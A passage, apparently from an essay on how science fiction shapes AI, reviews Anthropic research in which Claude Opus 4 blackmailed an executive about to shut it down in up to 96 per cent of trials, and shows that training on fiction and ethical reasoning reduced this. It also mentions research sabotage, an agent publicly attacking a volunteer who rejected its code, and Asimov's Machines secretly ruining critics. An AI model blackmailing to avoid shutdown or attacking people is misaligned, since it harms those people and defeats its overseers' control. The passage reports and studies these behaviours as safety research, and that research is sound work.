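Amodei's next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), uses fiction more cautiously. It opens with a scene from the film *Contact* in which a scientist says she would ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Amodei wishes he had their answer. He takes only the question from the film, so he doesn't risk adopting a wrong answer from it.

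### When AI learns from the stories

A story can affect AI even if it is poor evidence about AI. Developers first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of text, including much science fiction, and then train it to behave as a helpful assistant. If the later training doesn't prepare the model for some situation, the model may act as the earlier text suggests an AI would.

Researchers at Anthropic think this happened to their model Claude. In a test, Claude reads a fictional company's email and learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of trials. In the longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) point out that nearly all of the model's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations. They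 suggest that when it was given a job and an inbox, the model treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and played the AI accordingly. In a related test about sabotaging research, a Claude model behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if it had stepped further out of its trained character.

To test the idea, they had a model write fiction about superintelligent AIs that act in accordance with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. None of the stories was written to be about blackmail. They trained a model on 14 million tokens of this fiction (a token is a word or part of one), then on ordinary conversations, and compared it with a model trained only on the conversations. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less.

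A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19 per cent. In other experiments, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed an AI calmly handling ordinary difficult conversations and described its thoughts and feelings. In smaller models, the benefit of the documents remained after a later round of training by trial and reward.

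Explaining the reasons for good behaviour also mattered a great deal in other kinds of training. The rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, started at 22 per cent. Training on examples in which an AI simply refused very similar temptations lowered it only to 15 per cent, while examples that also included ethical reasoning lowered it to 3 per cent. Fiction helped, but the most efficient material was conversations in which Claude advised a human facing a dilemma. Three million tokens of these did as well as 85 million tokens of the similar temptations, which lowered the rate to about 1 per cent.

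The results also don't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail. The Next Web makes that claim in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), but Kutasov and colleagues say only that the model most likely learned its expectations of AIs from such stories. A remedy can work without showing what caused the problem, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. A more direct test would be to remove the stories about evil AIs from the original training text and see whether the blackmail stopped.

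After training on the larger mixture, the model still chose blackmail in about one in five trials. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, but Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on similar dilemmas. It had also trained Sonnet 4.5 on them, and that model almost never chose blackmail in the test but misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training. The experiments come from one company and mostly used its small and medium-sized models. Similar behaviour has also appeared outside tests. Anthropic (2026) describes an AI agent that published a personal attack on a software volunteer after he rejected its code.

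Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure what the stories need to contain. They wrote many of them to show good mental health, but they think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well. If so, it would matter which of these AIs a model learns from. The *Arbitrary* tells Linter that he is making a mistake and then respects his decision. Asimov's Machines are also kind, but a model that learned from them might conclude that a caring machine should secretly ruin its critics' careers.
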